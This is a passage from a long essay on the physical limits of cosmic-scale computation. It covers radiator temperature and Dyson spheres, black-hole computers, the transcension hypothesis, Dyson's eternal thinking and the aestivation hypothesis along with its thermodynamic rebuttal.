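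A mind built this way would think at several speeds, with local processors reacting quickly and slower layers combining their results and setting long-term goals. Curtis and colleagues suggest that there may be no maximum size for a single mind if its architecture can adapt to the growing delay. This seems right for a mind with slow global thoughts. But the larger it grew, the more of its thinking would happen in parts that had not yet received one another's latest results, and at some size it would be hard to say why it should count as one mind instead of many.

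Large systems could also move data physically. In one of the workshop's examples, a swarm orbits 3.3 light years from a black hole with ten million times the Sun's mass, and a single orbit takes about 30,000 years. Curtis and colleagues calculate that a courier carrying about 10²¹ bytes on such an orbit would match the average data rate of a radio link of a few gigabits per second. The comparison overstates the value of couriers, because a civilization able to build the swarm could presumably run more than one radio channel. Couriers also don't shorten the delay of an urgent message.

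Some designs are far from compact. Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) describes a proposal by the astronomers Greg Laughlin, Fred Adams and colleagues to compute with the carbon-rich dust that an ageing star blows outwards. Such a computer would suit only highly parallel work.

### Why heat needs room

A computer in space can lose heat only by radiating it. Each square metre of a black surface at temperature T radiates σT⁴ watts, where σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W m⁻² K⁻⁴. Shrinking a machine without reducing its power therefore makes it hotter. If a computer the size of the Earth had to radiate the Sun's entire output, its surface would reach about 60,000 kelvin, ten times that of the Sun's surface.

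A hotter machine also needs more energy to erase each bit. For a sphere of fixed size, Sandberg and colleagues find that the number of bits erased per second rises only as the three-quarter power of the energy supply. With sixteen times as much power, the temperature doubles and the machine can erase only eight times as many bits per second.

At 300 kelvin each square metre radiates 459 watts, so radiating the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts requires a sphere with a radius of about 1.7 AU, slightly larger than the orbit of Mars. Light takes 29 minutes to cross it. At 30 kelvin each square metre radiates a ten-thousandth as much, so the radius and crossing time are both 100 times greater, at about 172 AU and 48 hours. However, each erasure takes a tenth of the energy, so the agent can perform ten times as many with the same power.

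Wright worked this out more exactly in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*. For a sphere that captures all the light of a star with luminosity L and surface temperature T*, the maximum number of erasures per second is

r = (4/3) × L/(kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T*),

where T is the temperature of the sphere's outer surface. The last factor is the share of the starlight that an ideal engine can turn into work. The 4/3 comes from the physics of radiation, which carries away a third more entropy than the same amount of heat flowing into a heat bath at the same temperature. The table applies the formula to the Sun.

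| Surface temperature | Radius | Time for light to cross | Erasures per second | Area, compared with 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 K | 0.07 AU | 69 seconds | 2.6 × 10⁴⁶ | 1/625 |
| 300 K | 1.7 AU | 29 minutes | 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ | 1 |
| 30 K | 172 AU | 48 hours | 1.8 × 10⁴⁸ | 10,000 |

The exact gain from cooling the sphere from 300 to 30 kelvin is a factor of 10.5, close to the simple estimate. The main drawback is the amount of material needed. The rate of erasure grows only as the fourth root of the area, so doubling the material in a sphere raises its computing rate by about 20%. Wright estimates that a shell one centimetre thick at the Earth's distance from the Sun would take roughly the mass of the Earth. At the same thickness, the 300-kelvin sphere would take three Earth masses and the 30-kelvin sphere about 30,000, more than 60 times the combined mass of the Sun's planets.

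Wright concludes that anyone short of material should build a small, hot swarm, as close to the star as its components can survive. This supports staying compact only around each star. By Wright's formula, the material in one 30-kelvin sphere could enclose 10,000 Sun-like stars in 300-kelvin spheres, which together would make about 950 times as many erasures. An agent with plenty of material and only one star should build farther out, where it is colder. If it can reach other stars, it does far better to build many small spheres, at least for work that needs little contact between them.

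The formula also counts against the Matrioshka brain, the computer scientist Robert Bradbury's proposal for a set of computing shells nested like Russian dolls, each running on the waste heat of the one inside it. Wright shows that for computers at the Landauer limit the inner shells add nothing, because the total computation depends only on the temperatures of the star and the outermost surface. Nesting does help machines that use far more energy than the limit, because the work done in each shell ends up as heat that the next can use. Five shells at temperatures from 1,000 down to 10 kelvin could do work equal to about 3.6 times the star's energy output. Inefficient computers therefore have more reason to spread out around a star than computers at the limit.

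Reversible computing reduces the conflict between heat and delay. A machine that erased one bit per million operations could perform as many operations per second as the 300-kelvin sphere while releasing a millionth of the heat. Its radiator would need a radius of only about 260,000 kilometres, two thirds of the distance from Earth to the Moon, and light would cross it in 1.7 seconds. The machine would also leave nearly all of the Sun's output for other machines like it. This assumes that it runs slowly enough for friction to be negligible, which may require more hardware.

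### The cold edge of the galaxy

If heat is the main obstacle to computing, an agent might move somewhere colder. Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* (2005), proposed that advanced civilizations migrate to the outskirts of the Milky Way. Solid objects in interstellar space are heated mainly by starlight, since collisions with gas add only about a millionth as much heat. Far from the galaxy's centre, starlight weakens with the square of the distance, and an object's temperature varies with the fourth root of the energy it receives. A computer four times as far out would therefore be half as warm and could process twice as many bits per joule. This gain would shrink as the computer's temperature approached the 2.7 kelvin of the cosmic background radiation.

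Ćirković and Bradbury expect these civilizations to be small, compact and made of machines, so that they could travel slowly as stored information and use little energy. They see nothing to gain from scattering pieces of one across the galaxy. They argue that once an intelligence is complex enough, it becomes very hard to move part of it so far from the rest that signal delays matter.

The thermodynamic argument for a cold location is sound, but the benefit is small. Wright's formula uses the temperature of the machine's own surface, and if a computer uses a star's entire output, its own waste heat warms it far more than distant starlight does. The 30-kelvin sphere would be at 30 kelvin almost anywhere in the galaxy. A cold location makes a difference only to a machine that uses very little power for its size.

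Even such a machine would gain little by leaving the Sun's neighbourhood. Ćirković and Bradbury put the energy density of starlight here at 7 × 10⁻¹³ ergs per cubic centimetre and that of the background radiation at 4 × 10⁻¹³. A black object in this region, far from any star, would settle at about 3.5 kelvin. Outside the galaxy it would cool to 2.7 kelvin, which allows just under 30% more erasures per joule. The gain would be larger for a civilization that started near the galaxy's bright centre.

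Ćirković and Bradbury acknowledge that matter is also scarce at the edge of the galaxy, and they expect this to limit how far out a civilization would go. An agent that wanted a lot of matter would have to bring it along or collect it from a large region. The argument also depends on what such civilizations want. The last of the paper's eight assumptions, which Ćirković and Bradbury call the most controversial, is that advanced civilizations will tend to process information as efficiently as possible, whatever their biology or culture.

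### City-states and empires

Ćirković (2008) develops the case against expansion further in *Against the Empire*, comparing two deliberately simplified models. An "Empire-State" easily overcomes limits to its growth and spreads among the stars indefinitely. A "City-State" faces hard limits and concentrates on making the best use of what it has. Past a certain size, expansion makes the City-State less efficient because of delay, limited communication capacity and noise. Ćirković expects real civilizations to be mixtures of the two but much closer to the City-State.

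The paper's most original argument is that many transhumanists, people who hope technology will let humans outgrow their biological limits, contradict themselves. They attribute human ambition to natural selection, saying that people spread across the Earth because their ancestors competed for food, territory and mates. They also expect our descendants to be machines without genes or biological rivals, yet they assume these machines will go on colonizing as organisms do. Ćirković argues that if the biological causes disappear, most of the desire to expand should disappear too.

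This is a good reply to anyone who predicts expansion only because "life tends to spread", but it does not answer the claim that resources are useful for nearly any goal. A machine whose goal is to prove theorems does not need to reproduce, but it can still use more processors. Ćirković himself later accepted the claim about resources in his paper with Sandberg and Armstrong.

Ćirković also thinks that advanced minds would prefer digital worlds, which they could shape as they liked, to the physical world, which is harder to change. This may well be true, but digital worlds run on physical hardware. An agent satisfied with one world would need only a limited amount of hardware, but an agent that wanted as many worlds as possible, or wanted them to last as long as possible, would still need more matter and energy.

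The ethical and political arguments depend even more on the agent's values. Colonists might destroy alien life, and an empire with a large army is easier for a tyrant to take over than a city-state without one. These are reasons to stay home for an agent that cares about alien life or freedom, but a machine built to maximize computation might care about neither.

Ćirković admits that the argument from history is the weakest. Countless city-states flourished in Greece, Italy, Mesoamerica and elsewhere, compared with about two dozen empires, and he regards today's large states as unusual. But the number of states is a poor measure of who controls the land, because a single empire can absorb hundreds of cities. Even if expansion is rare, the few who attempt it might end up with most of the territory.

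The cost argument is more relevant to an optimizer. Ćirković doubts that interstellar expansion will ever be cheap and notes that Spain and Portugal probably lost more from their colonies than they gained. The comparison is loose because those empires had to govern and defend inhabited land, while a probe might find only rock and sunlight. He also argues that a civilization doesn't have to leave its star when the hydrogen runs out, because fusion releases less than 1% of a star's mass as energy and the gravity of the remnant could supply at least ten times as much. This would greatly postpone the need to move, but an agent that wanted as much energy as possible could get energy from every other star in the same way.

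### One mind or many

Delay limits the size of a mind that has to think quickly as a unit, but not the number of minds or the amount of matter a single owner can control. A person running a business doesn't need to think with the employees' brains. Likewise, an agent whose goal can be pursued in parallel could put a separate compact mind at each star and rarely communicate with them, unless it feared that distant copies would stop obeying.

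For example, an agent searching for proofs of a long list of theorems could divide the list among computers at a thousand stars. Results from the nearest might arrive within a decade and those from the furthest only after centuries, but the agent would still end up with about a thousand times as many proofs as one star could produce in the same working time. If it instead had one theorem whose proof required a single long chain of steps, the extra stars would barely speed up the work.

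Even an agent with a purely serial goal, which could do all its computing in one place, might want to bring distant resources home. Ćirković allows his City-State to do this with nearby planetary systems. It could add the imported matter to its memory or use it to keep the calculation going for longer. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a civilization could send matter back from distant galaxies and end up with about 2,700 times the original mass of its supercluster. Moving it would use up more than 90% of all the mass within reach, and the yield would be about 100 times smaller if gas and dark matter could not be used as fuel.

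## Would intelligence withdraw into ever denser matter?

An agent that wanted its parts close together could keep compressing them as far as physics allowed. According to Smart's transcension hypothesis, every civilization that survives long enough does this and ends in something like a black hole, whatever its members want. Ćirković, in *Fermi's Paradox*, places the idea in an older family of answers to Fermi's question. The Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had already supposed that we fail to notice ancient civilizations because they have evolved into a kind of "superreason" with nearly godlike powers.

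### The universe as a growing organism

Smart begins with identical twins, who have different fingerprints but both grow two eyes, reach puberty and age. He calls the unpredictable part of their lives "evolution" and the predictable part "development", and *The transcension hypothesis* proposes that the universe has both. Civilizations would then differ unpredictably in their languages and politics, but their passage from life to machine intelligence to black hole would be as predictable as puberty.

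An embryo develops predictably because natural selection has shaped its genes. Embryos that went badly wrong left no descendants. A universe could have a developmental programme in the same sense only if it too came from a line of ancestors. Smart therefore draws on the physicist Lee Smolin's proposal that black holes produce new universes resembling their parents, so universes with many black holes have the most offspring.

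No one has observed another universe or any sign of such inheritance. Even if Smolin is right, it is unclear why the process would involve intelligence. Collapsing stars have probably made around 100 million black holes in the Milky Way alone, so one more made by a civilization would make little difference. Smart (2021), in *The Goodness of the Universe*, concedes that little science yet exists to prove or disprove his belief that machine life is an inevitable stage.

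### Is there a trend towards density?

The evidence for the hypothesis comes mostly from the history of one planet. Smart presents it in a chapter of *Cosmos and Culture*, which Dick and Lupisella (2009) edited for NASA. He argues that the most complex structures of each era take up less space, work faster, pass more energy through each gram and need less material for a given job. He calls this STEM compression, for space, time, energy and matter. The most complex things were once galaxies, then stars and planets, living things, and cities, and soon they will be computers. Signals in electronics travel about ten million times faster than signals in nerves, which move at roughly 150 kilometres per hour.

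The energy figures come from the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson. Per kilogram, the Sun releases 0.0002 watts, plants use 0.09, a human brain 15 and a Pentium II processor from the 1990s ten million. A higher figure does not imply more intelligence, since the same list gives engines between 10 and 10,000 watts per kilogram, up to hundreds of times the figure for a brain. The Pentium's figure is also inflated. The whole processor drew some tens of watts, so ten million watts per kilogram implies that only a few milligrams of its mass were counted.

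A deeper problem with using power per kilogram as a sign of progress is that the best computers physics allows are reversible ones, which use hardly any power for the work they do. A civilization that built them would move down Chaisson's list as its machines improved. Density can therefore fall as efficiency rises, although Smart treats the two as parts of one trend.

Smart also counts gravity, the folding of DNA and the shrinking of transistors as instances of the same compression. These have different causes, so the collapse of gas clouds into stars gives us no reason to expect smaller chips. Trends in technology also often stop. Airliners became faster for decades but have stayed at about 900 kilometres per hour since around 1960. *Black Holes* repeats Lloyd's estimate that Moore's law, if it continued, would bring computers to the black-hole limit by 2205, but Lloyd had earlier called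 Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature". Smart himself writes that models of STEM compression must become "much more quantifiable and predictive".

The Barrow scale ranks civilizations by the smallest things they can control. Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2023) traces it to the cosmologist John Barrow's 1998 book *Impossibility*. The Barrow scale is the inward counterpart of the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by whether they use the energy of a planet (Type I), a star (Type II) or a galaxy (Type III).

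| Barrow level | What the civilization can control | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| I | Objects of its own size | 1 m |
| II | Genes | 10⁻⁷ m |
| III | Molecules | 10⁻⁹ m |
| IV | Atoms | 10⁻¹¹ m |
| V | Atomic nuclei | 10⁻¹⁵ m |
| VI | Elementary particles | 10⁻¹⁸ m |
| Omega | The structure of space and time | 10⁻³⁵ m |

Barrow put humanity at about level IV. Vidal argues in *Black Holes* that there is more room to explore below our scale than above it, since the bottom of the scale is 35 powers of ten smaller than a metre, while the observable universe is only about 27 powers of ten larger. He adds that small technology is cheaper and that there is no reason for its progress to slow down before it reaches the bottom.

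Intelligence seems unlikely to withdraw into ever denser matter, because reaching smaller distances takes more energy per particle. The Large Hadron Collider, a ring 27 kilometres around, probes distances of about 10⁻¹⁹ metres. To reach 10⁻³⁵ metres with magnets of the same strength, the ring would have to be more than 2,000 light years around. Someone may find a cleverer method, but for now, trying to reach that scale seems to be a reason to build something enormous.

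### Black holes as computers

Smart thinks the trend ends in black holes because they seem ideal for computing, harvesting energy, travelling into the future and meeting other civilizations. The computing claim has the most support from physics. Lloyd showed that crushing his one-kilogram computer into a black hole would leave its speed unchanged but cut its memory from about 2 × 10³¹ bits to 4 × 10¹⁶, or roughly five petabytes. Every bit could then affect every other at each step, making the computer ideal for serial work on a small amount of data.

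The advantage depends on the black hole being tiny. In Lloyd's formulas, memory grows with the square of the mass, but the delay measured by a distant clock grows with the radius. The table also gives each hole's temperature, which matters for its use as a heat sink.

| Mass of the hole | Radius | Memory in bits | Time for a bit to change | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kilogram | 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ m | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 7 × 10⁻³⁵ seconds | 10²³ K |
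| The Earth | 9 mm | 1.4 × 10⁶⁶ | 0.4 nanoseconds | 0.02 K |
| The Sun | 3 km | 1.5 × 10⁷⁷ | 0.14 milliseconds | 6 × 10⁻⁸ K |
| 4 million Suns | 12 million km | 2.4 × 10⁹⁰ | 9 minutes | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ K |

The black hole in the last row is about the size of the one at the centre of the Milky Way, and each of its bits would change only once every nine minutes. A black hole's average density is inversely proportional to the square of its mass, so one with the mass of about 140 million Suns is no denser than water.

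Getting an answer out of a black hole is harder still. In classical physics nothing escapes from one, but quantum theory predicts that it gives off Hawking radiation and shrinks until it is gone. Work in string theory suggests that this radiation carries scrambled information about everything that fell in. If so, Lloyd writes, one could in principle program a hole by choosing what to make it from, and read the result from subtle correlations in the radiation. A one-kilogram hole would last about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds and perform at most about 10³² operations. Lloyd leaves open whether computing with a black hole is possible even in principle, because that depends on a theory of quantum gravity that nobody has. Even if it is possible, it would not help a civilization that wanted to live inside, because the civilization would come out as radiation that somebody else would have to decode.

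Dvali and Osmanov (2023), in *Black holes as tools for quantum computing by advanced extraterrestrial civilizations*, more confidently expect all sufficiently advanced civilizations to compute this way. They argue that no other object of the same size can hold as much information, because anything that came close would be heavy enough to collapse into a black hole. Storing a bit with less energy makes it slower to read, and a black hole's reading time grows with the cube of its mass. Getting more memory without more delay therefore requires adding holes instead of enlarging one, so they predict large farms of microscopic black holes.

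In their example, a black hole that takes a second to read has a mass of about 1,200 tonnes and is far smaller than a proton. Making it takes as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in a week, but by Lloyd's formula it would hold only about 5.5 × 10²⁸ bits. The same mass of ordinary matter, with one bit on each atomic nucleus, would hold about 200 times as many and, unlike the black hole, would still exist a second later. Black holes store more than the same mass of ordinary matter only above roughly 260,000 tonnes, and reading one of that size takes about four months. They are the best memory for an agent that is short of space, but space is unlikely to be scarce in a mostly empty universe unless delay matters a great deal.

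The farms would also use a lot of energy. Each hole turns its mass into radiation as it is read, and Dvali and Osmanov calculate that the Sun's entire output could replace only about 7,700 of the one-second holes every second. Unless an agent could capture and reuse the radiation, it would need a star to power this kind of inner space.

### Energy, cold and slow time

Matter spiralling into a fast-spinning black hole can release up to about 50 times as much energy per kilogram as fusion does in stars, according to *Black Holes*. Roger Penrose also showed in 1969 how to extract energy from a black hole's spin. Both methods work from outside the black hole, and the first needs a steady supply of matter, so an intelligence would have reasons to settle nearby and bring matter to it.

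*Black Holes* mentions the mathematician Louis Crane's suggestion that a black hole would be perfect for waste disposal, and the waste a computer most needs to get rid of is heat. A black hole with the mass of the Sun is about 44 million times colder than the sky, so in principle a joule could erase about 44 million times as many bits if the heat went into the hole instead of the sky. The expansion of the universe will take about 300 billion years to make the sky that cold.

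However, the hole is so small that it can absorb very little heat. A machine at one kelvin that surrounded it could radiate only about 42 watts into it, and at a thousandth of a kelvin only 4 × 10⁻¹¹ watts. The hole at the centre of the galaxy could absorb around 7 × 10¹⁴ watts from a machine at one kelvin, but at that temperature the saving compared with the open sky is less than threefold. A black hole is therefore a good heat sink for a computer that runs extremely slowly but a poor one for anything that uses the power of a star.

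Smart also values black holes because time runs slowly near them. The horizon is the boundary from which nothing returns, and a clock held above it at a height of 1% of the hole's radius ticks at a tenth the rate of a distant clock. A mind there would see the outside world run ten times faster, so by its own clock it could learn of the world's discoveries sooner. But it would also do only a tenth as much computing per year of outside time, a serious loss if it has rivals or a deadline. It could get the same effect anywhere by slowing its processors, as *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions* (2019) points out for machine minds on long journeys.

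Going through the horizon is worse. Someone falling in from far away would see the clocks behind them run slow, at half their normal rate by the time they crossed. They would then have little time before reaching the centre of the simplest kind of black hole, one that does not spin: at most 15 microseconds for a hole with the mass of the Sun, and about a minute for one with the mass of four million Suns. Vyacheslav Dokuchaev has calculated that stable orbits can exist inside some supermassive black holes, and Vidal takes this to mean that their interiors may be habitable. But radiation keeps falling into real black holes, and it is far from certain that their inner regions would stay calm enough.

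The hope of meeting other civilizations has the least support. Smart writes that a few astrophysicists "have speculated" that black holes might connect all their inhabitants instantly. Time dilation near a black hole could make a long wait feel short, but it cannot bring two black holes together. Most black holes within a galaxy will never meet, and the expansion of space will permanently separate those in distant galaxies.

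### What would count as evidence?

Smart predicts that radio leakage from every young civilization will stop as its machines take over, and that its planet will later vanish from view. He expects the oldest civilizations to be in an inner ring of the galaxy, so planets with signs of life should be unusually rare there.

Astronomers have not been able to test either prediction properly. They have detected no signals leaking from another civilization, so they cannot check whether such signals stop, and they have not confirmed life on any distant planet, so they cannot compare how common it is in different regions. Even if they observed the predicted patterns, other causes could explain them. A civilization would also go quiet if it switched from broadcasting to cables, and exploding stars, which are more common in the inner galaxy, might keep life rare there. A planet that collapsed into a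 black hole would still leave evidence, because its gravity would pull on its star as strongly as before.

Other proposed evidence comes from X-ray binaries, pairs in which a black hole or neutron star pulls gas from an ordinary star. Smart suggested looking at pairs with very unequal masses. In 2011, Vidal counted 18 systems with a black hole and suggested that some might be civilizations feeding on a star. He proposed looking for signs that something regulates the flow of gas, or for a black hole lighter than three Suns, which he thought might be artificial. Such a light black hole would be weak evidence, since two ordinary neutron stars of 1.4 solar masses each can merge to form one just under that limit. Very unequal masses also have a natural explanation, because heavy stars collapse early and light ones live for a long time. In a later chapter in *The Beginning and the End* (2013),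 Vidal replied to ten objections but left open whether any of these systems is artificial. He offered a prize for further work on the question.

In Dvali and Osmanov's proposal, a civilization that withdrew into black holes could become easier to detect. The small, hot black holes they propose as computers would emit neutrinos, particles that pass through almost any shield, at energies that the IceCube detector in Antarctica can measure. If every high-energy neutrino in the observed flux came from such computers, the Milky Way could contain at most about 42,000 civilizations using the full power of a star in this way, which is a very loose limit. Fewer than about 2,500 would be too faint for IceCube to detect.

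The stage before the black hole might also be visible, because planets' worth of computers would give off heat. *Slysh haloes* (2026) notes that very cold machines would shine mainly at submillimetre wavelengths, between infrared light and radio waves, where nobody has yet searched properly. Existing telescopes could survey the nearest stars for this glow.

### Denser, but not content with less

Even if Smart is right that intelligence moves inward, it would still acquire resources. In his account, the civilization first turns its planets into computing matter, which is why he expects them to disappear from view. Its lack of interest in the stars would make little difference to anyone living on one of those planets.

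Building the black holes would take resources too. Crane, in *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* (2009), considers how to make small, hot ones by focusing intense bursts of light. He estimates that the machine would need only a small part of the Sun's output, but it would also need material from space and a large fleet of robots. An agent that could do this could reach other bodies in its solar system, and would probably have started to use them.

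As with reversible computing, greater density would reduce the demand for matter only if the agent wanted a fixed amount of computing. If it wants as many operations as possible, a design that does a thousand times as much with each kilogram lets every asteroid support a thousand times as many operations, so trips that weren't worthwhile before may become so. Vidal expects a civilization's energy use to keep growing in the same way where energy is plentiful. Transistors have followed this pattern, since data centers have grown even as the transistors in them have shrunk for decades.

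Black holes would strengthen the incentive to gather matter for an agent that wanted memory above all. Doubling the mass of ordinary matter doubles the number of bits it can store, but doubling the mass of a black hole quadruples it, so a second Earth mass adds three times as many bits as the first. Only an extraordinarily patient agent would benefit, because by Dvali and Osmanov's formula a black hole with the mass of the Earth would take more than 10⁴⁷ years to read. An agent that did value such a memory would have reason to gather matter from as far away as it could and pack it all into one place.

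Miniaturization also makes travel easier. *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions* describes small, slow probes that could carry populations of digital minds between the stars with almost no chance of detection, and calls this an unexplored form of transcension. A civilization that spread through the galaxy this way would seem to an observer to have left the universe.

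## Would it pay to wait until the universe is colder?

An agent has to decide when to compute as well as where. Physicists disagree about whether it should save its energy for the distant future, when the universe will be colder and a joule could erase more bits. Their dispute grew out of an older question about whether life could use the cooling of the universe to go on forever.

### Dyson's plan for endless thought

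In 1979 Freeman Dyson worked out how a society might think forever on a finite store of energy. He assumed that consciousness depends on a creature's structure rather than its material, so an equivalent creature could in principle exist at any temperature. At half the temperature, everything in the creature would happen half as fast, though it would not notice. Each thought would also produce half as much heat, because the heat released for a given amount of entropy is proportional to temperature. A society that kept cooling could therefore have infinitely many thoughts using a finite amount of energy, just as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never exceeds 2.

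The difficulty is getting rid of the heat. The power such a society needs falls with the square of its temperature, but the maximum power a fixed amount of matter can radiate falls with the cube, so below a certain temperature the society would overheat. Dyson proposed that the society hibernate part of the time while its radiators keep releasing heat. In his example, the society's temperature and the fraction of time it spends awake both fall as t^(−3/8), where t is the age of the universe. When the universe is 256 times older than today, the society is an eighth as warm and awake an eighth of the time. It then thinks at 1/64 of its original rate and uses 1/512 of its original power.

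Over the whole future, the plan allows an infinite amount of thinking on a finite amount of energy. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as present-day humanity would need only about as much energy as the Sun radiates in eight hours. *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* (2002) calls the requirement of unlimited computation on limited energy "Dyson's condition". If the temperature and the fraction of time spent awake both fall as t^(−p), the plan meets this condition only when p is more than 1/3 and no more than 1/2. A society that cools more slowly runs out of energy, and one that cools faster has only a finite number of thoughts.

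### The coldest the sky will get

Dyson assumed that the sky would cool towards absolute zero. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), pointed out that it will not if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. In an accelerating universe, every observer is surrounded by a horizon, and nothing beyond it can reach them. Quantum theory predicts that this horizon gives off faint radiation, as a black hole's does. The radiation's temperature is ħH/2πk, where H is the long-run rate of expansion. Sandberg and colleagues give a value of 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin.

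This radiation could not power a machine, but it would warm anything colder than itself. Each thought therefore requires a minimum amount of energy, and a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts. *The Beginning and the End* cites a 2004 work in which Dyson himself concludes that the plan fails if the acceleration continues.

Krauss and Starkman had further objections that do not depend on acceleration. One is that a hibernating society needs an alarm clock, and every clock eventually breaks. If it breaks while everyone is asleep, nobody can repair it. Sandberg and colleagues partly answer this by noting that a system that slowly keeps adding backup copies has some chance of lasting indefinitely, at least until its matter decays.

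Reversible computing does not make endless computation possible either. A civilization can collect only a finite amount of matter, so its memory is finite and it must eventually erase old thoughts to have new ones. Krauss and Starkman add that a machine that gives off heat ends each calculation in a lower energy state, and a finite machine has only a finite number of these states. They conclude that life can't be eternal in any expanding universe, although they expect physics to allow it to last at least 10⁵⁰ years.

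### The case for sleeping

An agent that cannot compute forever can still try to compute as much as possible, and a final temperature helps it do so. If the sky cooled without limit, the agent would always gain by waiting a little longer and so would never use its energy. Sandberg and colleagues call this the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge".

To cool from 2.7 kelvin to its final temperature, the universe must cool by a factor of 10³⁰, or about 100 halvings. At one halving every 12 billion years, this takes 1.2 trillion years; Sandberg and colleagues give 1.4 trillion. Their aestivation hypothesis is that advanced civilizations are waiting for this, because each joule would then erase up to 10³⁰ times as many bits as today. A joule used 12 billion years too soon erases only half as many bits, so it makes little sense to start early. A mind running on a computer could stop the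 computer and experience the wait as an instant.

Once the civilization wakes up, its own waste heat keeps it warmer than the sky. Sandberg and colleagues consider one spread over a supercluster of galaxies, with a radius of about 163 million light years. If it used a single watt, it would settle at 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ kelvin and could make 3.8 × 10³³ erasures per second, about ten trillion times as many as a watt allows at room temperature. Using power faster warms the machine, so each erasure takes more energy. A civilization with a deadline therefore gains from a later one, but 10,000 times as long to work lets it make only ten times as many erasures from the same fuel.

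They calculate three cases for a civilization that uses all the ordinary matter in its supercluster as fuel. The last column compares each case with using the same fuel at 2.7 kelvin, which would allow about 7 × 10⁸⁴ erasures.

| Case | Temperature | Power | Time to use the fuel | Erasures | Gain over 2.7 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish before protons decay | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K | 5.7 × 10²¹ W | 10³³ years | 2.5 × 10⁹⁰ | 360,000 |
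| Stop cooling when it no longer reduces errors | 10⁻⁸ K | about 10¹⁰ W | 5.7 × 10⁴⁴ years | 10⁹³ | 270 million |
| Run as cold as possible | about 10⁻³⁰ K | about 10⁻⁷⁵ W | about 10¹³⁰ years | 10¹¹⁵ | about 10³⁰ |

Sandberg and colleagues give 10⁸⁰ erasures for the civilization that finishes before protons decay. This must be an error, because the same fuel would allow more erasures today, and their own values for power, time and temperature give the figure in the table. With the corrected figure, continuing for hundreds of billions of times longer, at 10⁻⁸ kelvin, yields only about 760 times as many erasures, rather than the ten trillion times as many that the printed figures suggest.

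The famous 10³⁰-fold gain applies only to the coldest machine, which would need about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat of each erasure. Sandberg and colleagues regard a machine at 10⁻⁸ kelvin as more realistic. Below that temperature, most memory errors come from quantum tunnelling, which further cooling does not prevent. They expect the sky to be that cold in around 270 billion years, though if its temperature halves every 12 billion years, it would take nearly 340 billion. A 270-million-fold gain would still be a very good reason to wait, if the physics behind it were right and protons lasted long enough.

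### A sleeper has to expand first

As an explanation of the empty sky, the hypothesis rests on six assumptions:

1. Some civilizations mature much earlier than humanity.
2. They can expand over large volumes and control what is there.
3. They have solved their coordination problems.
4. They can hold their territory against other civilizations.
5. At least some of them aestivate.
6. Aestivation is largely invisible.

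A forecast about one superintelligence built on Earth requires only that it be able to expand, keep its parts acting together and hold on to what it had taken. It doesn't matter whether anyone matured before us, how many others chose to sleep, or whether an astronomer could see them.

Coordination matters because one impatient group could wake early and use up what the rest had saved. Sandberg and colleagues therefore treat a civilization as a singleton, a single top-level decision-maker that can settle conflicts among its parts. They suggest that colonies might keep following decisions made before launch even after losing contact with home, especially if those decisions were self-enforcing.

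To secure resources, the civilization expands first, while distant galaxies are still within reach, and only then goes to sleep. It leaves automatic systems to stop its own members from starting early and newcomers from using up the matter. One likely rule would be a ban on self-replicating probes. Sandberg told Gizmodo that humans could test the hypothesis by launching many such probes, but that this would be risky because, if the sleepers are at all competent, "their robot guardians will show up to stop that".

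A civilization like this would be inactive only in the sense that it did little computing. It would already control its whole territory, and anyone living there would have to obey its rules.

### One bit of order erases one bit

The main objection to the hypothesis predates it. In 1997 Wei Dai suggested on a mailing list that advanced civilizations would want to cool their computers far below 3 kelvin, because erasing a bit at that temperature still takes 2.87 × 10⁻²³ joules. Hanson (1997), in *the ultimate refrigerator*, replied that the scarce resource is negentropy and that erasing a bit uses one bit of it at any temperature. If erasing used less negentropy in the cold, he argued, one could build a perpetual motion machine by erasing bits somewhere cold and reversing the operation somewhere warm.

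That cycle would deliver energy, but only as any heat engine does, by letting heat flow from the warm place to the cold one. The apparent saving comes from using up the temperature difference, which is itself a store of negentropy. Hanson's conclusion therefore holds, as long as we count a cold place as a resource that can run out.

Hanson and Sandberg discussed this question in 2014, before the aestivation paper appeared. Sandberg (2014), in *for the fermi paradox fans*, asked how to reversibly put a bit into the cosmic background radiation, and suspected that making a supply of order for future error correction would take more resources now than later. Hanson (2014) replied in the same thread that one swaps the unwanted bit for a known bit in a store of negentropy, equivalent to a large memory full of zeros.

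In their 2019 rebuttal, Bennett and colleagues first construct a situation in which waiting does pay, because the original paper did not specify one. The civilization has a reservoir that can do a great deal of work but cannot take in entropy. A raised weight is close to such a reservoir, since it can drive a machine as it falls, but nobody can store a trillion random bits in its height. The entropy of the erased bits must then go into the sky, which uses kT ln 2 of the weight's energy per bit, where T is the sky's temperature. If the sky were ten times colder, the same weight would erase ten times as many bits.

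Real reservoirs are different, because nearly everything in today's universe is out of balance with something else and can absorb entropy. Suppose an agent owns two blocks of stone, one at 400 kelvin and the other at 100, and each takes 1,000 joules to warm by one degree. An ideal heat engine between them can power a bit-erasing machine, which puts its waste heat into the colder block. No energy leaves the pair, so the process ends with both blocks at 250 kelvin. Their combined entropy has by then risen by

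1,000 × ln(250² / (400 × 100)) = 446 joules per kelvin,

which is enough to erase 4.7 × 10²⁵ bits. The temperature of the sky does not appear in the calculation, so the agent would get the same number of erasures today or in a trillion years.

The agent loses nothing by doing this at once. The blocks contain as much energy as before and can still give up their heat when the sky is colder. Over both stages, the agent makes exactly as many erasures as it would have if it had left the blocks alone until the end. In *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, a post about the rebuttal on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that there is no "penalty for early withdrawal".

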